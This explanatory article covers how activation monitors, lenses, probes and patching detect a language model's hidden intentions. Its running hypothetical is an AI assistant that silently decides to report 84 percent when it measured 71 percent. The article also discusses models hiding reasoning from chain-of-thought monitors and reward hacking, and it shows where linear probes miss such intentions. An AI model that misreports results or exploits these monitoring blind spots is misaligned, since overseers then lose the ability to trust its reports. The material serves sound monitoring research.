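# Monitoring model intentions that drive behavior but cannot be read at the output

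## How a language model's internal states are read and tested

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, that users don't see. A *latent-state monitor* checks these activations while the model is in use and flags any that suggest deception or some other misaligned aim. The monitor needs a *reader*, which is any procedure that estimates what information activations contain. The simplest reader applies the model's own output layer to them, but it cannot detect some internal states that change the model's behavior. How much this matters for monitoring depends on what other readers can detect.

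For example, a company might have an AI assistant run an experiment and write up the result. The measured accuracy is 71 percent. After processing the instructions and the log, but before writing the first word of the report, the assistant may already have decided to report 84 percent. Because the output contains nothing false yet, a monitor would have to find that decision in the model's activations.

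### Why anyone would read activations

Most monitors read what the assistant writes rather than its internal states. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in this method but acknowledges that it misses some misbehavior. The monitor can easily catch a false figure if the assistant writes that it will round the figure up to 84. But if the reasoning text doesn't mention the rounding, the monitor has no evidence until the false figure appears, and perhaps not even then, since 84 looks like any other number.

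Models have become better at reasoning without writing out their steps. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it out could also settle on a figure without writing it down.

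In 2026, the evidence shifted on whether models can also keep chosen content out of the text they do write. In March, OpenAI published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control, and it expected chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies, and a model's ability to omit something does not show how often it does so. Still, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from AISI's own testing that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

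A model computes every word of its output from its activations, so a decision that shapes the output has to pass through them at some point. This makes activations attractive to monitor, and companies already build detectors that do so. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes detectors that flag, in real time, a model that is gaming its task instead of doing it, and other researchers have built similar detectors for deception. But a decision can pass through the activations without being recognizable there. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that monitors may raise false alarms on legitimate reasoning and that models may learn to hide suspicious activity from them.

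### From prompt to prediction

A model with 32 layers, given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies between models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, an introduction to these techniques for non-experts. If the Eiffel Tower prompt comes to ten tokens, the model looks up a vector for each, which might be 4,096 numbers long, and these ten vectors enter the first layer.

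Each layer has two parts. An attention step lets every position take in information from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones. A second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that was already there. With $h_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling steps,

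$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is $h_{\ell-1}$ with the attention result already added. The running vector at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the *residual stream*. Since layers only add, the stream after layer 20 is the sum of the original token vector and everything that the first 20 layers wrote. For this prompt one can picture the early layers joining the pieces of "Eiffel Tower" into one landmark, the MLPs adding facts about it at the position of "Tower", and later attention steps carrying the city over to the position of "of". Real models are messier than that.

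After layer 32, the *unembedding*, a fixed matrix $W_U$, turns the last residual-stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own direction in the matrix, and its score measures how far the vector extends along that direction. The model converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token, here "Paris". It then appends that token to the prompt and runs again to get the next one.

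By this point the run has produced a vector after each of 32 layers at each of ten positions, about 1.3 million numbers in total. The unembedding uses only the vectors after the last layer, and it scores only the next token. This is a problem for the monitor in the misreporting case, because an honest report and a dishonest one may both begin with "The". The output scores just before that first word could be nearly the same in both cases.

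### Ways of reading

The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding early. ("Logits" are the scores before the model converts them into probabilities.) Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U.$$

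LayerNorm is the normalization that the model already applies before its unembedding, and it brings the vector to a standard scale. The formula for the model's real output is the same, except that the brackets contain $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add. The lens sets those additions to zero and returns the prediction the model would then make. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens at layer 20 over the token "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, well before the model has to name a city.

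The logit lens is the standard example of an *output-aligned reader*, which reads along the directions the unembedding uses. It assumes that a middle layer holds information in the format the last layer uses, which is often false. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. Such layers may still hold the information, but along other directions.

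Their remedy, the *tuned lens*, puts a learned correction in front of the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, $A_\ell$ alone has nearly 17 million entries. Training adjusts only this correction, not the model, to bring the lens's probabilities at layer $\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree. Training uses no human labels, which keeps the lens from learning facts that the model's own output does not reflect. This is an advantage over other trained readers. However, the lens is trained to match the model's predictions for the next token. Detecting a state that bears on a figure three sentences later does little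 to improve that match, so training does little to make the lens detect it.

A *linear probe* gives up the vocabulary altogether. It is a trained linear classifier that predicts a label of the researcher's choosing from the activations. For a yes-or-no label,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b),$$

where $w$ is a vector of weights, $b$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To build one for the misreporting assistant, a researcher might collect 400 past runs, half of which ended in a false report, record the activation at layer 16 on the last token of each prompt, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the false reports and low for the honest ones. Nothing ties $w$ to the unembedding. It can point in any direction of the 4,096-dimensional space.

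A linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually separate the 400 training runs perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern, so researchers score probes on *held-out* data, runs that were not used in training.

Testing a probe on held-out data does not rule out every shortcut. Suppose that the 400 runs come from 40 experiments, ten runs each, and that the assistant misreported some experiments nearly every time. A probe can then do well on held-out runs by recognizing which experiment they came from. *Control labels*, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, measure how much this shortcut can achieve. The researcher flips a coin once for each experiment, gives all ten of its runs the resulting label, and trains a second probe on these labels. If the real probe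 reaches 92 percent on held-out runs and the control probe reaches 85 percent, most of the real probe's success may come from recognizing experiments. If the control probe reaches only 55 percent, the real probe is also using other information in the activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) defines how linearly decodable a concept is as the difference between the two held-out scores, called selectivity.

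Papers on monitoring often report *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two misreporting runs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest runs scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a misreporting run with an honest one, and the misreporting run scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

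AUROC does not account for how rare positive cases are, which can determine whether a probe is usable as a monitor. If one run in 10,000 contains a false report, a probe with a threshold that catches 90 percent of false reports and flags 1 percent of honest ones would have an excellent AUROC but produce about a hundred false alarms for each actual false report.

### Ways of intervening

Even a probe with a high score shows only that information is available in the activations. Barez and colleagues point out that this information may be left over from earlier processing and that later layers may never use it. Researchers test whether a state affects behavior by changing the state and observing what the model does.

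*Ablation* removes something. A researcher can overwrite a component's activation with zeros or with its average over many inputs, or can take out a single direction $w$ and leave the rest of the vector alone:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

For example, removing the direction $w = (1, 1)$ from $h = (3, 4)$ leaves $(-0.5,\, 0.5)$, which has no component along $w$. The test for the assistant would be to remove the direction that the misreporting probe found and let the model write its report. If the report now gives 71 percent, and removing a random direction does not have the same effect, the probe's direction contributed to the lie. If the report still gives 84 percent, the direction may have played no part in the lie, or the model may also hold the same information elsewhere.

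*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run of a model with one from another run. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two landmarks. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". In a third run, the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation on the landmark at one layer with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. Every later layer then computes as usual. If the answer changes to "Paris", replacing that one activation was enough to change the city. A researcher can measure the effect using the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". If this difference is +5 before the swap and −3 after it, the patch moved it by 8. A full experiment repeats this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts, because a null result at one spot may only mean that the information was somewhere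 else.

*Steering* adds a chosen vector to the activations,

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v,$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. A common recipe for $v$ is a difference of averages. To steer refusal, a researcher averages the activations over prompts that the model refuses, averages them again over matched prompts that it answers, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the model turns down a request for a bread recipe once $v$ is added, the direction influences refusal. Barez and colleagues report that interventions of this kind do shift refusal strongly. They also warn that a steering vector can disturb several features at once or work through pathways the researcher did not intend. In patching, the new value is at least one that the model produced itself on some input. Steering offers no such assurance, so a successful steer shows that a direction *can* move the behavior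 and leaves open whether the model ordinarily uses it.

Reading a state and intervening on it can give opposite results. After layer 32 of the example model, the vector over "Tower" may well still carry the city, and a probe might easily read it. But replacing that vector with the Colosseum's cannot change the word that follows "of", because no attention step remains to carry information from "Tower" to "of". A state can also drive behavior when a reader finds nothing in it, which is the troubling case for monitoring. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) cites work by Nadaf on vectors that steer a model although the vocabulary readout cannot decode them. In such cases, the state may be hidden from every reader or only from the one that was used.

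## What it means for a state to be undecodable

A state that the vocabulary readout cannot decode may be easy to read with another tool. Whether a state is decodable depends on both the tool and the label it is used to predict, so any claim that a state is undecodable has to name both. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones in the model's activations reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy. On the same activations, probes trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99 percent at the fourth of seven layers.

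Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear decodability makes sense only for a given model, a location in it, a feature $f$ and a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs. The feature is linearly represented at layer $\ell$ if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ keep the average error within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{loss}\big(W h_\ell(x)+b,\; f(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

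A feature is linearly undecodable if no such $W$ and $b$ exist. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the feature cannot be read through the unembedding, which is one particular matrix.

### Grades of undecodability

The weakest grade is *unreadable by the unembedding*. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, give it a geometric definition. They asked models that take in audio to choose one of four emotions for a recording. Only the differences between the four answer scores matter for that choice, and three directions in activation space determine those differences. If $V$ is the space that these directions span, and the matrix $C$ computes the score differences, any activation $h$ splits into two parts:

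$$h = P_V h + P_{V^\perp} h, \qquad C\,P_{V^\perp} h = 0.$$

The second part is outside the readout, so changing it at the last step, by any amount, doesn't change the differences between the four scores. At an earlier layer the split is only a guide, because later layers can carry information from outside $V$ into $V$.

The models' answers left out much of the information in their activations. Averaged over ten combinations of model and dataset, the answers were right 47.4 percent of the time, while a linear probe on the full activation at the same position reached 75.2 percent. On one dataset, the best linear rule applied to Phi-4-MM's four answer scores reached only 35.4 percent, compared with 72.2 percent from the full activation. Peng and Nuchged then took directions outside the readout that carried emotion and replaced the activation's values along them with values from another recording,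 in which the same speaker said the same words with a different emotion. The answer usually stayed the same, so most of this information could be read by a probe but did not affect the answer. A state outside the readout is a greater concern for monitoring when it still drives behavior.

Whether a state counts as undecodable depends on which tokens one includes. Four token directions span at most four of the model's 4,096 dimensions, but the directions of a full 100,000-token vocabulary normally span all of them, leaving no part of a state outside. So when researchers report that the logit lens cannot decode a state, they usually mean that the relevant words do not rank near the top, not that the state has no effect on any score.

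A state is *unreadable by a lens corrected for depth* if the tuned lens, or a newer variant such as the Jacobian lens, also fails to show the relevant words. It is *unreadable by any linear probe* if no direction at that site separates the cases. When data are plentiful, a linear probe's failure is fairly informative, because fitting a logistic probe is a convex problem and training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. A state is *unreadable by a nonlinear probe* if a small neural network trained on the activations also cannot predict the label. This failure is harder to interpret, since the network may have been too small or its training may have stalled.

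Finally, the information may be *absent from the site* and held instead at another token position or in the weights. If an assistant is disposed to inflate results for one client, that disposition may exist only in the weights until the client's name comes up. In that case, a better reader at the same site does not help, and the monitor has to look elsewhere.

### Two intentions in a toy model

A toy model shows how much these grades can differ. Suppose the output layer reads a single coordinate $x$. The assistant reports 84 percent if $x$ is positive and the true 71 percent if $x$ is negative. Its intention $s$ is $+1$ if it intends to misreport and $-1$ if it intends to report honestly.

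In the first case, an early layer sets $x = -0.5$ and writes $s$ to a second coordinate, $y$. A later layer adds $2y$ to $x$. With $s = +1$ the final $x$ is $-0.5 + 2 = 1.5$, and the assistant reports 84. With $s = -1$ it is $-2.5$, and the assistant reports 71.

The logit lens, applied after the early layer, reads $x = -0.5$ and returns 71 in both runs. A linear probe with all its weight on $y$ makes no mistakes. If a researcher flips only $y$ from $+1$ to $-1$, the final $x$ drops from 1.5 to $-2.5$ and the lie disappears. So this intention drives the output and is easy to probe, but the logit lens can't detect it. The tuned lens, like the probe, would detect it, by learning to add $2y$ to $x$. If the model used $y$ only to choose a later word, the tuned lens would miss it, but the probe would still work.

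The second case is less kind to probes. The assistant now compares two systems, A and B, one of which the sponsor built, and it misreports exactly when the sponsor's system has lost. Let $a$ be $+1$ if the sponsor built A and $-1$ if the sponsor built B. Let $b$ be $+1$ if B won and $-1$ if A won. Then $s = ab$:

| Sponsor built | Winner | $a$ | $b$ | $s = ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | +1 | +1 | +1 (misreport) |
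| A | A | +1 | −1 | −1 (honest) |
| B | B | −1 | +1 | −1 (honest) |
| B | A | −1 | −1 | +1 (misreport) |

The early layer stores $a$ and $b$ in separate coordinates, and the four cases are equally common. A researcher fits a logistic probe $p = \sigma(w_1 a + w_2 b + c)$ to predict misreporting. At zero weights, $p$ is one half everywhere, so the error $p - \text{label}$ is $-s/2$. The slope of the loss with respect to $w_1$ is the average of $-sa/2$. Since $sa = ab \cdot a = b$, this equals the average of $-b/2$, which is zero. The slopes for $w_2$ and $c$ are zero for similar reasons. The loss is convex, so zero weights are the best fit, and the probe outputs 50 percent for every input.

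A hand-picked threshold that flags a run when $a + b$ exceeds 1 does a little better, getting three of the four cases right and missing the last row of the table. No straight line gets all four right. Measured by AUROC, every linear direction scores exactly 0.5, because the misreporting cases receive the scores $w_1 + w_2$ and $-(w_1 + w_2)$ and the honest ones receive $w_1 - w_2$ and $-(w_1 - w_2)$, so a misreporting case scores higher than an honest one as often as it scores lower.

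The model itself has no trouble with the product. For two signs,

$$|a+b| - |a-b| = 2ab,$$

and an MLP can build each absolute value from two ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and return zero for negative ones. The later layer can thus add $2s$ to $x$ as before, and flipping either $a$ or $b$ flips the report. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write out the weights of a small ReLU network that relies on the same function, a test of whether two inputs match.

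Stone color in Othello has this structure. A stone is black if it belongs to the current player and that player is playing black, or if neither is true. Its color is a product of two signs, which would explain why linear probes did badly on color and well on ownership.

| Reader at the early layer | First case, $s$ stored in $y$ | Second case, $s = ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 71 in every run | 71 in every run |
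| Tuned lens | recovers $s$ | same reading in every run |
| Best linear probe | perfect | AUROC 0.5 |
| Nonlinear probe | perfect | perfect |

After the later layer, even the logit lens can recover $s$ in both cases, because $x$ is now 1.5 or $-2.5$. One could also say that in the second case the early layer contains just two facts, and the model computes an intention from them only at the later layer.

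### The remaining layers as a decoder

Some reader always succeeds on what the model is about to do. Let $H_\ell$ be the full state after layer $\ell$, that is, the residual-stream vectors at every position. Everything that the model computes from then on depends on the prompt only through $H_\ell$. If $F$ stands for the remaining layers and the unembedding,

$$p(\text{next token}) = F(H_\ell).$$

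$F$ is a fixed procedure that takes activations and returns a prediction, so it counts as a reader. If an intention changes the next-token probabilities, $F$ returns different values for the states with and without it. At least one reader can therefore detect any state that affects the next token.

This guarantee is of limited use to a monitor. Running $F$ completes the model's current step and yields only the next token, which may be an uninformative "The". To reach the false figure, the monitor would have to continue the text, and the continuation depends on random sampling and perhaps on results from outside tools. The monitor could generate a hundred continuations and count how many contain a false figure, but that requires running the assistant a hundred times. $F$ also needs the vectors at all positions, whereas many probes use the vector at only one.

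$F$ also doesn't reveal what the model would do on a different prompt. An assistant that misreports only when nobody will rerun the experiment may be in a state that leads to an honest report when the prompt mentions a rerun. As a decoder, $F$ is nearly as complex as the model, and it returns "84" without marking the number as false.

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, built a general reader that works in the other direction, from an activation back to the prompts that could have produced it. They define the information in an activation $z$ as the set of inputs whose activations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of it:

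$$B = \{x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation that input $x$ produces, and $D$ is a measure of distance. A trained decoder proposes inputs for the set, and the researchers run each one through the original model to check that it belongs. If all the inputs in the set mention John but otherwise differ, the activation encodes John.

In one test, a two-layer transformer counted how often a letter occurred in a string. For a string with three g's, the activation before the first MLP was close to those of some strings with four. After the MLP, only strings with three remained within the threshold. Some information about the count was already present before the MLP, which moved different counts further apart and made them easier for later layers to use. InversionView needs no label chosen in advance, but someone has to look at the samples and notice what they share. An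 intention would show up only indirectly, as whatever the prompts that provoke it have in common.

### What stronger readers prove

More powerful probes can reduce blind spots, as the nonlinear probe does in the second toy case, but they may also perform computations that the model never does. If the later layer is deleted, the model never multiplies $a$ and $b$ and always reports 71. A nonlinear probe can still predict from the early layer, without error, whether the sponsor's system lost, because the probe does the multiplication itself. Its score is therefore no evidence that the model would ever multiply them.

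*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved how far this problem extends for a stricter test than probing. In this test, a researcher proposes an algorithm the network might be following, with named intermediate variables. An invertible function called an *alignment map* rearranges a layer's activations so that each variable gets its own block of coordinates. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, maps both activations, copies one variable's block from the second run into the first, maps the result back and lets the network finish. If the output always matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

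Their theorem holds that with no restriction on the map, any network passes for any algorithm, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable a place.
- The network solves the task.

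In outline, the proof builds the map like a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so the map can identify the input from the activation, then put the algorithm's value for the variable in one block and everything else in the other coordinates. A swap combines the value from one input with the remainder from another. The algorithm specifies an output for this combination, and the map sends the combination to an activation that makes the network produce that output. Such an activation exists by the third assumption. There are always enough activations because the combinations are countable and the possible activations are uncountable. Runs without a swap need no adjustment, since the network already solves the task.

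In experiments, the problem extended beyond the cases the theorem covers. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Nonlinear maps perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to models with random, untrained weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps followed the models' actual ability more closely, though they also sometimes scored above it.

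The *non-linear representation dilemma* is the problem of deciding which maps to allow when looking for an algorithm in a model's activations. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that the model stores in another form, but if they allow any map, they will find whatever algorithm they propose. There is no accepted principle for setting a limit in between. Probes have the same problem when any map is allowed. If every prompt produces a distinct activation, an unlimited probe can recover the prompt and work out any label that depends on it, which makes nearly everything decodable by some probe.

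Probe capacity therefore needs controls. The control labels described earlier measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. Other controls penalize the probe for complexity, or train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network to see whether the score falls. None of these has settled how complex a probe should be. The most useful control for monitoring may be to test the probe on new content. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear map failed when they tested it on sentences with names that were not in its training data. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, which they compare to an old philosophical argument that any physical system implements any computation under a loose enough mapping. They answer that a mapping explains something only if it predicts behavior in new situations.

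A monitor has to work on cases it was not trained on. If a nonlinear probe flags misreporting on new clients, new experiments and new kinds of report, a company can use it even if the probe does some of the computing itself. But the company cannot conclude that the model had already formed the intention at the layer the probe reads.

Negative results from strong readers also need careful interpretation. Sutter and colleagues looked for a copy of the first input in a small network, and all their maps, including the nonlinear one, stayed near 50 percent accuracy. Further tests suggested that the network contained the information but the nonlinear map was too small to extract it.

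Keeping the maps linear is safer, but it does not remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions. Suppose one coordinate, $g$, records whether a sentence's subject is male ($-1$) or female ($+1$), and another, $n$, makes the next verb singular ($-1$) or plural ($+1$). A map that reads $g + n$ and writes any difference to $n$ creates a false link between them. If one sentence is about "the man" and another is about "the woman", copying the second sentence's value into the first changes $g + n$ from $-2$ to 0. This raises $n$ from $-1$ to $+1$ and makes the verb plural, although no English speaker or competent model chooses between singular and plural verbs by gender. The paper also reports such maps in a real model, Pythia-1B.

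A more plausible false positive was a supposed "carry the one" variable for two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Swapping it changed the tens digit as expected. But removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, which suggests the model hardly used them to add.

### Does the architecture force information to be linear?

Cases like the product of two signs would matter less if transformers could not store information that way. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture favors linear codes. Attention copies information between positions by multiplying the source vector by fixed matrices, and the unembedding is also a fixed matrix. If such a matrix outputs a feature as a number $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the input vector, then the vectors from all contexts with the same feature value must have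 the same component along $w$ and can differ only in directions perpendicular to it. The feature therefore occupies the same subspace in every context, where a linear probe can find it.

The proof is sound, but the theorem covers only "communicable" features, and a feature counts as communicable only if a linear interface can already decode it. In the second toy case, $a$ and $b$ each qualify at the early layer, but $s$ does not. The MLP takes in the two signs linearly and computes their product internally. Saurez and colleagues also exclude features that act by determining which positions attention reads from, because that computation multiplies two activations together. The architecture therefore guarantees that whatever sets the next token's scores has a linear form by the last layer, but this guarantee does not extend to an intention at an earlier layer that an MLP has not yet converted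 to that form.

Their own experiment supports this. They trained a two-layer transformer to do modular division, with 97 possible answers, and replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 percent. Guessing would give about 1 percent, so the answer was partly encoded linearly, but most of it was not. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded, which shows that a nonlinear layer downstream allows a nonlinear code but does not require one.

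Linear probes can also fail to recover every feature that a layer stores linearly. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish representing features linearly from recovering them with linear probes. A layer represents features linearly if its activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A probe for one feature then picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to the probe. With $m$ possible features, of which at most $k$ are active at once, a nonlinear decoder needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions to recover them all. Linear probes need at least about $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ dimensions, and about $k^2 \log m$ are enough.

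For a million features with 20 active, a nonlinear reader needs roughly 200 dimensions and linear probes need between 1,400 and 5,500, ignoring constants. A crowded layer could therefore hold features that only a nonlinear reader recovers reliably. The result concerns recovering all features on all inputs, though, so one important feature might still have a clean direction of its own.

Most known exceptions to linearity are milder than the toy case. Lee and colleagues list studies in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, and others in which language models represent numbers on a spiral. No single line orders the seven days, but each day is a linearly separable point, as *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out. If a probe points at Monday, Monday scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.62, so a threshold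 of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days.

A linear probe on the same circle can fail for a different label. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so a probe on these two dimensions can detect the weekend but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday". If an assistant misreported on those three days only, a linear probe for misreporting at that site would do poorly, even though the activations contained all the information a monitor needed.

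The clearest example of a nonlinear code comes from small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, trained to repeat sequences. Geiger and colleagues report that these networks store each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's size, so when a symbol occurs twice, both positions are stored along the same line. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that used a nonlinear code for a variable that drives its behavior. This is reassuring about ordinary models, but researchers have looked for linear codes far more often than for nonlinear ones.

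A researcher whose linear probe fails has simpler options than an unrestricted probe. For the assistant with a sponsor, one linear probe can detect who built which system and another can detect which system won, and multiplying their outputs predicts every false report. This approach is difficult because the researcher must know which two facts to look for.

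## What it means for a state to be causally active

A state is *causally active* if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes what the model does. This definition covers three claims, and an experiment can support one without supporting the others.

For the misreporting assistant, a state is *sufficient* for the lie if adding it to an honest run produces the false figure of 84 percent. It is *necessary* if removing it from a dishonest run brings the report back to 71 percent. The model *ordinarily uses* the state if, without any intervention, the state differs between honest and dishonest runs and this difference helps to produce the difference in the reports.

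Small changes to the earlier toy model separate the claims. As before, $x$ starts at −0.5, and the assistant reports 84 only if the final $x$ is positive. Two coordinates, $y_1$ and $y_2$, are both +1 in dishonest runs and −1 in honest ones. A third, $z$, is 0 in every ordinary run.

| Later layer adds to $x$ | Change made in an honest run | Change made in a dishonest run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
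| $2\max(y_1, y_2)$ | $y_1$ to +1: reports 84 | $y_1$ to −1: still reports 84 | $y_1$ is sufficient but not necessary |
| $2\min(y_1, y_2)$ | $y_1$ to +1: still reports 71 | $y_1$ to −1: reports 71 | $y_1$ is necessary but not sufficient |
| $2y_1 + 3z$ | $z$ to 1: reports 84 | $z$ is already 0 | $z$ is sufficient but never used |

With the maximum, each coordinate is a backup for the other, so a researcher who tested only removal would wrongly conclude that the model ignores $y_1$. In the last row, $z$ can produce a lie but has never produced one, and a monitor on $z$ would never raise an alarm.

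### Information that a model holds but does not use

Removing decodable information often has little or no effect on a model's behavior. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes small models that process nested brackets. Linear probes recovered the nesting depth, a distance within the nested structure, and the open bracket that has to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that has to close next ruined performance.

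Even when a model relies on a token, it may use only part of the information a probe can find there. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer transformers to find the digit at position $D$ of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The textbook method divides $N$ by $B^D$, rounds down, and takes the remainder after division by $B$. The models solved 99.83 percent of new problems. At the token for $D$, a linear probe recovered the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, which suggests that the models follow the textbook method.

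When Darade and Thorat stopped the answer positions from attending to that token, accuracy fell to 32 percent, so the models' answers depended on something in it. They then replaced what the answer positions read there with values from another prompt. The model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84 percent of the time when the prompts differed only in $D$, and its answer never changed when they differed only in $N$ or only in $B$. The answer positions were therefore taking only $D$ from the token, not the quotient, which depends on all three numbers. A monitor could have read the quotient accurately from this token, which the model does use, and still been wrong to report that the model used the quotient from it to produce the answer.

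### Readable at one layer, active at another

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count shapes in simple images. The model treats each patch of an image as a token, and a separate CLS token gathers information from the patches and supplies the answer. In one experiment, the first image contained a square and a rectangle, and the second contained only the square. Huang and Chang copied the vector at the square's position from a middle layer of the first run into the same place in the second run, and the answer changed from 1 to 2. Both images contained the square, so the vector must have carried something about the rest of the first image. However, linear probes could not accurately recover the count from the shapes' tokens at those layers.

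The reverse was true in the final layers, where probes on object tokens exceeded 90 percent accuracy but swapping those tokens no longer changed the answer, presumably because the CLS token had already collected the relevant information. The CLS token also became readable before it became active. Probes on it reached about 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping it changed the answer only in the final ones. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing new information into the token, which would overwrite an earlier swap.

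The middle-layer object tokens matter most for monitoring, because they drive the answer and a probe reads them poorly. The poor readings may be partly due to the choice of label. When the first image had three objects and the second only the rectangle, moving the rectangle's vector from the first image into the second raised the answer from 1 to 2, never to 3. The vector therefore seems to carry a rough signal that there are more objects, which would not be enough for a probe that has to name the exact total from 1 to 10. A probe for "more than one object" might have done well. Limited data may also have hurt the probes, which had at most 750 training images for vectors of 768 numbers. The swaps gave the same pattern across 20 pairs of images, all in one model.

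Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, looked for a similar gap in a language model, Llama-3.3-70B Instruct. They generated 28 research-planning conversations between characters at four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor. The characters never stated their credentials. Just before the model wrote a turn, the researchers used a linear probe to predict the partner's level. The probe's accuracy peaked at 0.79 at layer 8 of 80 and fell to near chance (0.25) by layer 40.

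To test influence, Okamoto and Sarti took pairs of conversations that differed in one participant's expertise. They added the difference between the two activations to the target conversation at one layer and measured the result with a probe at the last layer:

$$E = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{target}}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probe's confidence that the partner has the level from the source conversation. $E$ is 0 if the patch has had no effect by the last layer and 1 if the source's value has fully replaced the target's. $E$ was 0.01 for a patch at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40 on.

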